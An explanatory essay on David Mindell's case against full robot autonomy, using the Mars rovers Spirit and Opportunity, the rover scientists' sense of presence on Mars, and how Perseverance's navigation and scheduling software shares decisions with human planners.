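# David Mindell on Mars rovers and human-robot teams in space exploration

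## Mindell's case against full autonomy and the rovers he used to make it

David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies how people and automated machines share work. In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, he argues that robots are not on their way to working without people. His examples include Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in 2004. Mindell argues that people on Earth directed the rovers' work all along, even though few robots work farther from their operators and distance might be expected to make a machine independent.

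Mindell came to the subject through undersea robotics. In 1988, straight out of college, he became a junior engineer at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Robert Ballard, who discovered the wreck of the Titanic, had cofounded the laboratory, where engineers were developing Jason, a robot that would work on the seafloor at the end of a fiber-optic cable. As Mindell recalls in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from the book, Jason's onboard computer could switch lights, instruments and thrusters on and off and do a little housekeeping. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", the feedback loop ran through a computer on the ship. He compares the robot to a telescope that people looked through.

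His later work moved to space and then to aircraft. *Digital Apollo* (2008) is his history of the computers and software that flew astronauts to the moon. With the company Aurora Flight Sciences, he helped build a cargo helicopter that could fly and land without a pilot. MIT's profile of him, *David A. Mindell*, lists 34 patents and more than 25 oceanographic expeditions. He writes about automation as an insider, and he has a stake in his thesis because he founded Humatics, which develops technology for robots that work close to people.

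*Our Robots, Ourselves* covers robots at sea, in the air, in war and in space. Mindell chose extreme environments because people have had to rely on robots in them for 30 or 40 years, often because they could not go themselves, so there is a long record to study. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he told MIT News in *Robots and us*. His argument therefore depends on the strength of its cases, which include the Mars rovers.

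### Three myths

Mindell argues against three ideas that he calls myths. The quotations here are from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, as given in Hathaway's review of the same title.

The myth of linear progress is the belief that technology moves "from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to fully autonomous robots". In a talk at Google soon after the book came out, Mindell said that he and his colleagues at Woods Hole had all been convinced that ocean exploration would go this way, from Alvin, a submarine that carries three people, to remote robots like Jason, and then to vehicles that run by themselves. A family tree of the institution's vehicles seems to show that progression, but the ones at the top are hybrids, which people sometimes steer and sometimes leave to run alone. Alvin also remained in use, and its engineers recently gave it software originally meant for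 autonomous vehicles.

The myth of replacement is the belief that "machines take over human jobs, one for one". Mindell answers that automation rarely just mechanizes a task. More often it makes the task more complex and adds to people's workload or shifts it around. His favorite illustration is the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the automation abruptly handed control to the crew. The autopilot had changed the pilots' job to include watching the system and being ready to take over at a bad moment, and their skill at flying by hand had faded for lack of practice. One pilot pulled the stick back while the other pushed it forward. Mindell thinks the designers could have kept the automation and had the computer hold the aircraft steady while the crew worked out what had happened.

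The myth of full autonomy is the belief, which Mindell calls utopian, that robots "can operate entirely on their own", now or in the future. His own helicopter is the plainest example. It could use lidar, a laser scanner, to survey the ground and choose a landing spot. Mindell's team described the idea to Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, since people like them would be receiving the supplies. The Marines were horrified by the idea of a ten-ton helicopter coming at them at 100 knots. So the engineers gave the person on the ground a few simple commands (abort, circle, choose another zone) that anyone could learn in 15 minutes, and kept the complicated algorithms underneath. After the aircraft flew in 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* still ran the headline "Navy Drones With a Mind of Their Own".

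In 2015 his best-known target was Google's driverless car. Goldberg wrote in a review for *Nature* that Google had announced that the least reliable component of its cars was the human driver trying to take over, and had removed the steering wheel. Mindell thought this was a mistake and predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service, which makes his position on cars much harder to defend than it was then.

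### The perfect five

Mindell describes his alternative to full autonomy using a scale he takes from Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT. At level 1 a person does everything by hand, and at level 10 the machine does everything. Mindell disputes engineers' tendency to assume that level 10 is both the hardest to reach and the best. He thinks both descriptions belong to what he calls the "perfect five", a system in which the human is in control, can see what the automation is doing and has reason to trust it, and can turn functions on or off as the situation changes. The number itself matters less to him than the freedom to move up and down the scale.

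Mindell got the idea from the first moon landing. He says Neil Armstrong landed Apollo 11 with the computer still on, although in the popular story Armstrong switched it off at the last minute and landed by hand to avoid a crater. Armstrong had been using a highly automated mode, in which the computer flew toward a target that he could move across the surface like a cursor. He changed to a less automated mode, in which he set the spacecraft's tilt with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch at his left. The computer held the tilt he set, and his commands still passed through the software. On Sheridan's scale, he lowered the level of automation but stayed well above 1.

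The legend that Armstrong landed manually persists. Even Mindell describes him as "turning off the automation" in the conclusion of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, which he read aloud at Google. Quional, a blogger who reviewed the book in *Book Review*, came away thinking the landing was manual.

Mindell is at least as interested in the history of the computer as in the landing. The American spacecraft had a more sophisticated computer than the Soviet spacecraft of the time but was less automated. The Soviet spacecraft had analog computers and were highly automated, so their crews had little to decide. The American spacecraft had a general-purpose digital computer so advanced that for a couple of years it took 60 percent of U.S. output of integrated circuits. Its engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home, but they ended up building a rich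 set of instruments and controls, partly because the astronauts asked for it.

That is good evidence against the assumption that better computers displace people, but weaker evidence that Armstrong's way of landing was better. Nobody flew the same approach in automatic mode for comparison, and the astronauts who pressed for controls were not neutral about who should fly.

### Where the people are

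Mindell wants to drop the question of whether a vehicle is "manned" or "unmanned". He would rather ask where in the system the people are, who they are, what each does and when.

Although Jason was labeled an unmanned vehicle, it kept more people busy than Alvin, which took a pilot and two others to the bottom. Jason had a pilot, an engineer, a navigator, a data logger, and a chief scientist who sat behind the pilot and directed the dive. They all sat in a van on the ship's deck, where there was room for ten or twenty more people, and reacted to the pictures as they came up the cable.

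Asking when people act does the most to widen the search for the humans in a robotic system. In Mindell's account, a programmer puts human intentions and a human picture of the world into software that will run later, so someone who wrote code years before a mission is among the people in the system. This matters less for Jason, because its pilot is on the ship above and can correct whatever the programmers failed to foresee. On Mars nobody can step in immediately. "In space, great distances force us to spread out cognition over time," Mindell writes in a line from the book that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Our Robots, Ourselves Quotes*.

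### Spirit and Opportunity

NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, were each about the size of a golf cart. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, managed the mission for NASA, and the team ran the rovers from there. The rovers left Earth in June and July 2003. According to JPL's *20 Years After Landing* (2024), Spirit landed on January 3, 2004 and Opportunity on January 24, each inside a cluster of airbags that bounced around 30 times before coming to rest. They landed on opposite sides of the planet, Spirit in Gusev Crater, which may once have held a lake, and Opportunity on Meridiani Planum, a plain with deposits of hematite, a mineral that often forms in water.

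Spirit and Opportunity were sent to find out whether Mars had once been wet. Each rover had cameras on a mast about as high as a person's chest, and an instrument that could pick out promising rocks from a distance. A jointed arm carried a microscopic camera, two spectrometers to identify what a rock was made of, and a grinding tool to expose fresh stone under the weathered surface. Each rover was designed to last 90 days, and before the landing JPL hoped each would drive up to 40 meters a day and up to a kilometer in all. Spirit's mission lasted until 2010. Opportunity covered about 45 kilometers and operated until a dust storm cut off contact in June 2018.

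The team counted time in sols, or Martian days. A sol lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds, according to NASA GISS's *Technical Notes on Mars Solar Time as Adopted by the Mars24 Sunclock*, so a working day that follows the sun on Mars starts about 40 minutes later each day by a clock in California.

Distance was the larger difficulty. Mars is on average 225 million kilometers from Earth, and a radio signal travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second:

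225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second = 750 seconds = 12.5 minutes

Sending a command and getting back a picture of the result takes 25 minutes, half of it in each direction.

The delay changes because Earth and Mars orbit the sun at different speeds and are sometimes on the same side of it and sometimes on opposite sides. *Distance to Mars*, an explainer from Space.com, puts the closest approach on record at 56 million kilometers, in August 2003, when the rovers were already on their way. A signal takes about 3 minutes to travel that distance and a little over 22 minutes to travel the farthest distance, 401 million kilometers. A round trip therefore takes between about 6 and 45 minutes. The "20 minute time delay" that Mindell mentioned at Google is near the top of the one-way range.

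The speed of a newer rover, Perseverance, which landed in 2021, shows how the signal delay affects driving. On December 10, 2025, it covered 246 meters in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 meters a minute, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Suppose someone in Pasadena were steering it with a joystick at the average distance between Earth and Mars and saw a boulder ahead. The picture would already be 12.5 minutes old, and a command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive. In those 25 minutes the rover would have gone about 40 meters. The driver could safely move it one meter at a time instead, waiting for a new picture after each move. But covering 40 meters, the most JPL had hoped to get from Spirit or Opportunity in a day, would then take nearly 17 hours, and those rovers needed sunlight for power.

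Even a driver willing to wait for each signal would not have continuous contact with the rover. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains that the engineers who command Perseverance have to reserve time on one of the Deep Space Network's large antennas, which must point at Mars just when the rover wakes and turns its own antenna toward Earth. The drivers study images of the terrain, mark out a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 meters apart, and send the whole plan for the rover to carry out. When Spirit and Opportunity were new, Fox News reported that their software and stereo cameras would let them steer around obstacles while out of contact with the ground.

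Mindell rejects the idea that the two Mars rovers are explorers in their own right, although they can find their own way around rocks and JPL called them "twin robot geologists". In a passage that MIT News quotes from the book, he describes them as "more like programmable, mobile laboratories than scientists". At Google he said, "The robots up there are not doing any geology on their own." He said people on the ground controlled them remotely, though the communication delays mean this can only have been done by sending plans in advance. He acknowledged that the rovers have "certain autonomous features that are used at certain times".

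## How scientists on Earth came to feel present on Mars

The rovers did no geology on their own; scientists in Pasadena did it, although none of them had been to Mars. Mindell says that over time the scientists developed an "immensely intense feeling of presence on the red planet".

Presence is a person's sense that the world around them is real and that they are in it. In *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover*, Chiappe and Vervaeke (2021) take that definition from earlier research and call this sense "telepresence" when it comes through a machine. Under the strict definition of telepresence, the person also stops noticing the machine.

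Feeling present in a place is different from being there physically or being able to act there, though the three are easily confused. The crews who fly Predator drones for the US Air Force are far from the battlefield, yet they may watch a single farmhouse for hours and then fire a missile at it. Mindell reports that they suffer post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as Air Force airplane pilots. A cinema audience can feel present in a place without being able to change anything there. An astronaut in a stiff spacesuit is physically on the moon but may still struggle to turn a screwdriver.

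The rover team worked from Earth and could act on Mars only by sending a plan and waiting. Mindell's claim is therefore that the scientists felt present there, and it matters to his argument only if that feeling was connected to their work.

### The Jason control room

Mindell had felt something similar on the ship above the undersea robot Jason, where he often stood watch as navigator. Jason's pilot, Martin Bowen, told him that he would forget about his body at the controls and project himself onto the ocean floor. Mindell recalls that if somebody bumped your chair, you could be convinced for a moment that the robot had crashed into a rock.

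Mindell doubts that the pictures alone made people in the van feel present on the seafloor. The van had five or six monitors, and the images were only as good as old-fashioned color television. He gives more weight to the constant talk in the van, where everyone questioned and speculated about what Jason's cameras showed in what he calls a "real-time seminar". Alvin took people much closer to the seafloor, but only three at a time, and he thinks it could never produce the same effect.

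This is one participant's memory, and people in the van had more than conversation. The video was live, the robot responded at once, and a keystroke could move the ship a few meters. The evidence from Jason alone doesn't establish whether the company of others in the van or the controls made people feel that they were on the seafloor.

The signal delay between Earth and Mars ruled out live control and left the rover team with its pictures and its conversation. Mindell said at Google that the team came to understand the landscape as much through large paper maps, which they could explore together, as through computer screens. In a passage of his book that Chiappe and Vervaeke quote, he writes that the scientists' perceptions, their teamwork and the rovers "make a kind of cognitive sense", because the team sees things, decides, sends commands and sees the results. He also thinks the delay helped,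 because it gave people time to study the data closely and argue about it.

### Clancey and Vertesi among the rover team

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, observed the rover science teams in 2004 and later interviewed six of the scientists, who were between 34 and 67 years old at the landing. In *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* (2009), he describes living on Mars time with the 37 scientists who ran Opportunity, in a room at JPL with heavy black shades over the windows.

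The scientists talked as if they had been outdoors. Michael Carr, who had worked on every Mars mission, said he had spent his career looking down on the planet and now found himself on the ground. He did not entirely like it, because the view was so narrow. James Rice, a geologist, said he put himself in the scene "with two boots on the ground". Nathalie Cabrol noticed that when colleagues asked for a picture of what was "behind us", they turned their heads.

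David Des Marais explained that when the scientists wanted to reach a rock, they first consulted engineering diagrams to work out where the rover's body would fit. Over time they used the diagrams less, because they had gained a sense of that body. Clancey calls this "becoming the rover".

Clancey concludes that the scientists were the explorers and that the technology "simply does their bidding". He is replying to a well-known astrobiologist who told a conference in 2006 that the rovers "are functioning as scientists". In his view, when team members said that the rover was exploring, they meant that they were. He also suggests that they talked this way because the mission gave no scientist individual credit for a discovery, and identifying with the rover made that easier to bear. This explanation doesn't quite fit Mindell's account, since a person could take pride in the rover without having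 much sense of being on Mars.

Mindell's book, as Chiappe and Vervaeke cite it, illustrates the team's deep sense of presence with the line "We were all there, together, through a robot!" The same words appear in Clancey's interview with Cabrol, where "we" includes the six billion people who, as she put it, discovered a new site on another planet on the day Spirit landed. She was describing a public event, so the quotation is weak evidence of what it was like to plan a rover's work for months.

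The six scientists had won places on a mission that some of them had waited about 20 years for, so they were unlikely to call it dull, although one said that comparing the olivine in one rock with the olivine in the next "kind of gets boring". Janet Vertesi's evidence is harder to attribute to enthusiasm, because much of it concerns how people moved their arms.

Vertesi studied the team for her doctorate at Cornell University, working alongside its scientists and engineers at JPL and around the country. According to Air & Space's *Our Favorite Martians*, she had full access to the science team's daily work. As a Canadian citizen, though, she could not enter the rooms where controllers sent commands to the rovers.

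She found people doing a "rover dance", as she called it. They spread their arms behind them like solar panels, or shuffled backward while explaining an observation. Some of this was practical. Chiappe and Vervaeke retell her story of a camera operator who held her hands to her head to represent the rover's two main cameras, then turned at the waist to work out how the rover would have to move to photograph a target. To imitate the rover's arm, scientists raised the right upper arm to shoulder height, let the forearm hang with the fist toward the floor, and swung it only in the few ways the rover's arm could move. There was a correct way to do this, and team members could recognize one another by it. John Wright, one of the drivers, told Air & Space that he had to remember to use his left arm, though, because the rover's shoulder joint is on its left side.

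Vertesi calls this "technomorphism", the reverse of treating a machine as a person. With practice, the scientists could look at a raw, distorted fish-eye picture and judge which rocks the rover could reach. This skill was useful because misjudging the reach could lose them a day.

She also collected stranger stories. One scientist was gardening when their right wrist seized up, and then learned at the next planning meeting that Spirit's right front wheel had stuck. Another needed shoulder surgery at about the time Opportunity's arm developed a stiff shoulder. Coincidence can explain both. The stories are evidence of how attached people were to the rovers, which is different from feeling present on Mars.

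### How a whole team can be present

Most research on telepresence concerns one person with a joystick, who moves a hand and sees a robot's hand move. The rover scientists had no joystick, and the still pictures they received did not usually show the rover's tools at work. Chiappe and Vervaeke, both in university psychology departments, tried to explain how anyone could feel present under these conditions, and how a team could do so together.

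They start from a theory by two other researchers, Riva and Waterworth, in which people feel present in a place when they succeed in carrying out their intentions there. The theory has three levels:

- Proto-presence comes from fine control of the body over 10 to 500 milliseconds, as when a hand adjusts its grip to the thing it is grasping.
- Core-presence comes from doing a particular thing to a particular object over half a second to three seconds, without attention to the separate movements. Getting out of the way of something coming toward you is an example.
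- Extended-presence comes from forming longer-term goals that the place makes possible.

On Mars, they argue, the scientists had no proto-presence, because the rover made the fine movements, often many hours after engineers had programmed them. The scientists did have extended-presence. For example, the team decided that Opportunity should explore Victoria Crater, which is 800 meters wide, and that it should first drive around the rim taking pictures to find a way in. People drew possible routes on orbital images, marked them as drafts, and put question marks where they needed to know more. Core-presence came from choosing one rock to grind or one patch of soil to measure, naming it so that everyone meant the same one, and later checking that the rover had completed the task.

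In their view, the sense of presence was collective because the scientists decided together what the rover would do. No one person could send the rover anywhere, and a plan became final only after the chair had asked each group of scientists whether it was "happy". This process helps explain Mindell's remark about teamwork.

Parts of this explanation are strained. Core-presence normally depends on feedback within about three seconds, but feedback from Mars took until the next day. With that delay, core-presence is hard to distinguish from extended-presence, except that the plan involves a specific rock. Agreeing on a plan also does not mean sharing a feeling of presence. Rice told Clancey that he had argued for taking Spirit counterclockwise around a rock formation called Home Plate. He lost to colleagues who feared that the rover would run short of power as winter approached, and he accepted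 the decision. According to the theory, he then shared the team's intention to go clockwise, but nobody measured whether he felt as present on the route he had opposed. Chiappe and Vervaeke acknowledge that they rely on Clancey, Vertesi and a memoir by the mission's lead scientist, Steve Squyres, and they propose testing the theory with questionnaires and laboratory simulations.

Later experience at JPL gives Mindell some support. Engineers there developed OnSight for Curiosity, a rover that has worked on Mars since 2012. OnSight is a headset program that lets people walk through a three-dimensional view of the terrain and see where their colleagues are looking. Most sessions lasted under 20 minutes and had a single user, and scientists kept doing most of their work with the older tools. If immersive pictures were what made them feel present on Mars, they would presumably have used the headsets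 more. The headset's lower resolution may be enough to explain why they didn't, but they evidently could work without being surrounded by a view of Mars.

### Whether delayed contact counts

Quional, the blogger who reviewed Mindell's book, came away wondering whether contact this slow is telepresence at all. By the usual engineering standard it isn't. Two space researchers, Dan Lester and Harley Thronson, put the longest tolerable delay for direct control at about 200 milliseconds, which fixes how far away the operator can be:

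0.2 seconds × 300,000 km per second = 60,000 km, or 30,000 km each way

Mars is on average 7,500 times farther than that. The Space Review's *Human spaceflight, and the reason for (almost) being there* draws a higher limit of 75,000 kilometers from the same work, but Mars is still 3,000 times farther than this limit. The essay calls the rover operators' sense of presence "profoundly compromised" because they send a command to look at a rock, go out to lunch, and come back to find out what the rock looks like.

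These limits apply to the presence a joystick gives, which the rover team plainly lacked, and do not show that Rice was wrong about how the work felt to him. Even at short range, the feeling of presence does not always match the degree of control. *Space Science Opportunities Augmented by Exploration Telepresence* (Anderson, Adamo and colleagues, 2020) reports that delays of 50 to 90 milliseconds already weaken the sense of presence in virtual environments, while surgeons operating through robots can do acceptable work with delays of almost 500 milliseconds. The scientists' presence on Mars seems to have been mostly trained imagination, corrected each day by new pictures. "Telepresence" overstates this, but Mindell can drop the word and keep his observation that people learned to think from the rover's position.

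The harder objection is that rovers get far less done than people would. Squyres called it an "unfortunate truth" that most of what his own rovers do in a perfect sol "a human explorer could do in less than a minute", and Rice himself complained that they were "so slow and plodding". Centauri Dreams' *Robotics* (2012) quotes Squyres alongside the case for sending people made by Ian Crawford of Birkbeck College, London. The Apollo astronauts spent a total of 12.5 days on the moon, only 3.4 of them outside the lander, and brought back 382 kilograms of samples from more than 2,000 locations. Four decades later, by Crawford's count, papers based on Apollo were still accumulating at least as fast as papers based on Spirit and Opportunity. Much of that lead comes from having the rocks in laboratories on Earth, so this is not purely a comparison of people with rovers in the field. Still, the rover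 scientists' sense of being present on Mars did nothing to close the gap.

The usual reply is about cost. In a comment under the Centauri Dreams article, one reader guessed that a crewed mission to Mars would cost as much as 300 more rovers like Spirit. If that guess and Squyres's ratio are both right, 300 rovers working at once would do less in a sol than one astronaut does in five hours. But they would work in 300 different places, and would continue for years if they lasted as long as Spirit and Opportunity. Both figures are too rough to settle the question, but together they make the choice between astronauts and rovers look much closer than Squyres's remark does alone.

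Mindell would presumably reply that slowness improved the thinking, and a little evidence supports this. On Opportunity's twenty-fifth sol, Clancey heard the chair of the planning group warn the scientists against grinding into rocks out of curiosity and ask them to say which hypothesis each use of the grinding tool would test. A geologist with a hammer rarely has to justify each blow. But Clancey also saw that at a new site the team often just wanted to find out what was there, regardless of the rule. No one has compared the reasoning of a slow team with that of a fast one on the same terrain.

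A different complaint is that the idea of inhabiting a rover adds nothing. Stephen Pyne, who has also written about exploration, calls it a "conceit" in *Life among the MERtians*, his review of Clancey's book *Working on Mars* for *Physics World*. He points out that people seem content to explore the other planets with robots alone. Mars is different because people imagine living there, and he thinks this makes Clancey care too much that somebody should be there already, which Pyne says "isn't necessary".

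He is right about the label. The mission was a journey of discovery whether or not anyone in Pasadena felt present on Mars. But his objection doesn't apply to Vertesi's camera operator, who was working out what a machine could do by trying it with her own body. Engineers also had software that simulated each set of commands before they sent it, so the gestures were never the only check, and the team might have managed without them. "Becoming the rover" is still worth keeping as a description of how people planned.

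### People on the spot

Mindell does not treat remote work as a replacement for sending people into space. His chapter on space also covers the repair of the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits close enough to Earth for astronauts to reach it. Crews made five repair visits over about 15 years, and Mindell describes the work as a choreographed dance of humans and robots, all linked through wider networks. The astronauts were physically present and could act at once, but they still depended on machines and on colleagues elsewhere. Leaving the job to robots alone would have been risky at the time. *State of the Art in Robotics* (2005), part of a National Research Council report on ways to keep Hubble working, warned that robotic abilities demonstrated in laboratories faced many hurdles in real environments.

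It is less clear whether the repairs were worth the money. Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees estimate that America and Europe could have replaced the telescope seven times for what they spent on the five missions, according to *The End of Astronauts* (2022), Reason's review of their book. That is a strong argument against sending the crews, but it does not contradict Mindell's account of how the crews worked once there.

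Some researchers propose a halfway arrangement for Mars, in which astronauts would stay in orbit or on one of its two small moons and drive robots on the surface with almost no delay. This would resemble the Jason van, with a spacecraft in place of the ship. Anderson and colleagues argue for this approach in a study that grew out of two workshops at the Keck Institute for Space Studies in 2016 and 2017.

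Their argument about cost rests on the rocket equation. To deliver a given mass to a destination, a mission must first put a larger mass into low orbit around Earth, most of it propellant. The ratio between the two is

mass in Earth orbit ÷ mass delivered = e^(Δv / (g × I))

where Δv is the total change in speed the trip requires, g is the acceleration of gravity at Earth's surface, and I measures the efficiency of the engine. For an engine that burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen (I = 450 seconds), the ratio is 3.6 for a one-way trip to Deimos, the outer moon, and 9.1 for a trip to the surface. Landing therefore takes 2.5 times as much mass, and they conclude that two missions to Mars orbit would cost about as much as one to the ground. Mass is only a stand-in for money, and the sum compares equal loads at the two destinations. On the other hand, it leaves out the trouble of getting home. A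 vehicle able to lift a crew off Mars would weigh more than 20 tons on arrival, and engineers had so far managed to land about one.

Astronauts in orbit could also work through sterile robots, with less risk of contaminating places where Martian life might survive. Nobody has yet shown that they could do good geology this way. In the summer of 2013, Fong, Bualat and colleagues first tested the idea by having astronauts on the International Space Station control a rover on Earth. But Anderson and colleagues concede that trials had involved little more than driving rovers around and setting out sensors, and that nobody had real experience of doing field geology this way.

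### Intimate partners

Mindell had taken a position on these issues before he wrote *Our Robots, Ourselves*. In *The Future of Human Spaceflight* (2009), Mindell, Uebelhart and colleagues asked why governments should send people into space at all. The paper expanded a 2008 paper from an MIT research group.

They divide the reasons for sending people into space into primary and secondary objectives. A primary objective is one that only the physical presence of people can achieve, whose benefits exceed what the same money could do elsewhere, and which is worth a significant risk to human life. They count exploration, national pride and international prestige as primary. Science is secondary, along with economic development, new technology and education. People in space may well do good science, but science alone does not justify the expense and danger of sending them. On this view, even if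 Squyres's remark is exactly right, it is not a sufficient reason to send a geologist to Mars.

Mindell and colleagues also recommend that NASA use robots "not only as precursors but as intimate partners in human missions". The common plan had been for robots to scout and people to follow, which reverses the order in the myth of linear progress. They instead want a mix of physical and remote presence, with human and robotic explorers working together.

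If exploration is a primary objective, only people who are physically there can achieve it, yet Clancey found people exploring Mars from a darkened room in Pasadena. Mindell and colleagues deal with this by tying exploration to the expansion of human experience and allowing that the meaning of "experience" is changing. They write that today's cultural values make remote presence a "critical complement" to being there. The case for sending astronauts therefore depends partly on what the public counts as having been somewhere. It would be weaker if enough people came to agree with Cabrol that everyone was on Mars in January 2004.

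## What people decide and what the rover decides

No matter how present the scientists felt on Mars, they still had to tell a machine what to do there. Four terms describe how people and a machine can divide that work, and one drive illustrates them all. Suppose a team wants its rover to reach an outcrop 100 meters away, with boulders in between.

In teleoperation, a driver steers the rover moment by moment while watching through its cameras. Jason's pilot worked this way, but the signal delay rules it out on Mars.

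In supervisory control, the drivers send a list of commands: forward 20 meters, turn left 30 degrees, forward 15 meters. The rover carries them out with nobody watching, and the drivers check the pictures afterward to see where it ended up. The drivers still make every decision about the route to the outcrop, but in advance.

In shared control, people and the machine each make some of the decisions. The drivers might place a waypoint on each side of the boulders and let the software find a route between the waypoints.

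Delegation means handing over a decision within limits that people set beforehand. The drivers let the software choose the route around the boulders, but they forbid it to enter a certain patch of sand or climb a slope steeper than 16 degrees.

A modern Mars drive is usually both supervisory control, because people send a plan and check the result, and shared control, because they have delegated the path to the rover. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study based on interviews with staff from two Mars missions, predicts that more decisions will be "delegated to the flight system" and notes that operators must then convey their intent to it. For example, a driver who delegates the path instead of specifying every turn has to express the reason for a detour as a limit the software can apply.

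### One sol in 2004

Software made few of the decisions on the Spirit and Opportunity missions. Clancey followed Opportunity's scientists through sol 25, a month into the mission, and his account shows where each decision was made.

The work started with data from Mars, and interpreting it was entirely the scientists' job. They were eager to see it, and Nathalie Cabrol recalled coming in hours before a shift to watch it arrive. At the first meeting of sol 25, half a dozen scientists gave short talks, using charts with titles like "Locations and things to do for Mineralogy". Their colleagues sat in five clusters, four organized by scientific theme and one responsible for long-term planning.

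They also chose the hypotheses and the targets, but the chair decided what counted as a good reason. At that meeting, the chair warned them not to use the rock-grinding tool without a hypothesis to test. The rule made sense for a machine that many people had to share and that could fail any day.

Later in the sol, the chair's group asked each cluster what it wanted the rover to do, and the scientists agreed on one plan. Some compromises lasted weeks. When Spirit set out for hills about 2.4 kilometers away, nobody knew whether it would survive the trip, and some scientists feared that a "forced march" would leave them with very little data. The team agreed to keep driving but to repeat a set of key observations every fourth sol.

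Engineers then decided how the rover would do what the scientists wanted, and turned the plan into a sequence, about eight hours of coded instructions for the next day. The sequence specified which instruments the rover would use, where and for how long, when it would drive, and when it would sit still to recharge its batteries.

The rover made only small decisions itself. It could steer around rocks when the drivers allowed it to, and stop if something went wrong. Its onboard software also analyzed images to detect dust devils, as *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) recounts. Otherwise the rover followed the sequence. At the end of the sol, the scientists met again to review progress and the next day's plan, and they resumed their argument because of the new results.

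### The path

AutoNav, the software that finds a path between waypoints, was already on Spirit and Opportunity, but it was slow. According to SpaceWar, those rovers could drive at most half a meter before they had to stop to work out the next move. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can map the ground and choose a path while driving.

This has greatly increased how far a rover can go. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that Perseverance drove 411.7 meters on June 19, 2025, with its autonomous hazard avoidance on for all but about 9 meters. The farthest Opportunity drove in one sol was 219 meters. Perseverance passed Opportunity's total of 45.16 kilometers on October 11, 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, while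 Opportunity took almost 15.

JPL also says that Perseverance has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain on more than 90 percent of its total distance, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. According to a breakdown by Maimone and colleagues, which covers the mission up to December 2025, the rover drove 75 percent of the distance in its hazard-avoiding mode and 23 percent following a path sent from Earth. The figures probably differ because the rover sometimes maps the ground while following a path it was given. The 75 percent figure is therefore the better measure of how much of the distance the rover drove on paths it chose itself, and it is still about 15 times the figure for Spirit and Opportunity.

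Rover planners set the rover's limits by choosing waypoints and marking keep-out zones. They need these zones because AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes but, according to NASA, does not recognize sand. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again.

Planners also limit how far the rover may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. At first AutoNav could not drive it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand dunes. That was enough for nearly all the driving in the first three years. Between March 20 and May 24, 2024, however, Perseverance could not use AutoNav at all because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers revised the limits, using repeated simulations to check that a higher tilt would do no harm, and rewrote parts of the software. The rover then attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees under AutoNav,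 which no Mars rover had done before.

During a drive, the rover compares successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved. If its wheels are turning but the view hardly changes, it is slipping. People on Earth check the whole drive afterward, sometimes long afterward. On sols 350 to 352, Perseverance drove 509.75 meters under a single plan, with no intervention from the ground. NASA says the team uses such plans mostly over weekends and holidays.

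### The timing

Until October 2023, engineers sent Perseverance a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, sleep period and heating period. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that this was wasteful because planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would last or how cold a motor would be, so they assumed the worst and added a margin. A study of Curiosity found that activities took, on average, 28 percent less time than planners had allotted.

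If a drive scheduled for 100 minutes finishes after 72, a rover on a fixed schedule sits idle for 28 minutes until the next item is due. Perseverance would also lose energy during the wait, because just staying awake uses more power than it generates.

On Board Planner schedules the rover's activities itself instead of following fixed times. Operators send up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a time window and any conditions, such as taking pictures of the new location only after the drive. The software takes the activities in order of priority and finds each one a slot that fits the battery, heating and other conditions, without rearranging earlier choices. A more thorough search might produce a better schedule, but the planner has to share a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the rover's software.

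When the drive in the example ends early, the software can bring the next activity forward or put the rover to sleep. When a drive overruns, the software can delay later activities and drop any that no longer fit in their time windows. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) call this artificial intelligence in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. It is the older kind of AI, a scheduling procedure that engineers wrote out step by step.

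The scientists had to be persuaded that they would keep control of their observations. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reproduces the message to them: "YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen". The scientists choose the activities and the windows in which they may run, and the software adjusts the times within those windows. Operators also require that no drive be planned to take the battery below 40 percent. The mission left several of the planner's abilities switched off because their benefits did not justify the testing.

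The engineers tested the planner against 154 requirements and dealt with 57 anomalies before letting it run a sol. They tried it on Mars in stages, starting with about half an hour of dummy activities and working up to a whole sol of real ones. More than 150 staff took a course in how it behaved. *Crosscheck*, a tool described in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), shows the schedule to the people planning each day and explains why a given activity did not fit. The explanations help because a planner that works in strict order of priority can drop an activity for reasons that are hard to see from the plan.

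The record since then is good. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system up to early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. None of the 25 forced a return to fixed schedules. Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the planner had run 656 sols by September 2025.

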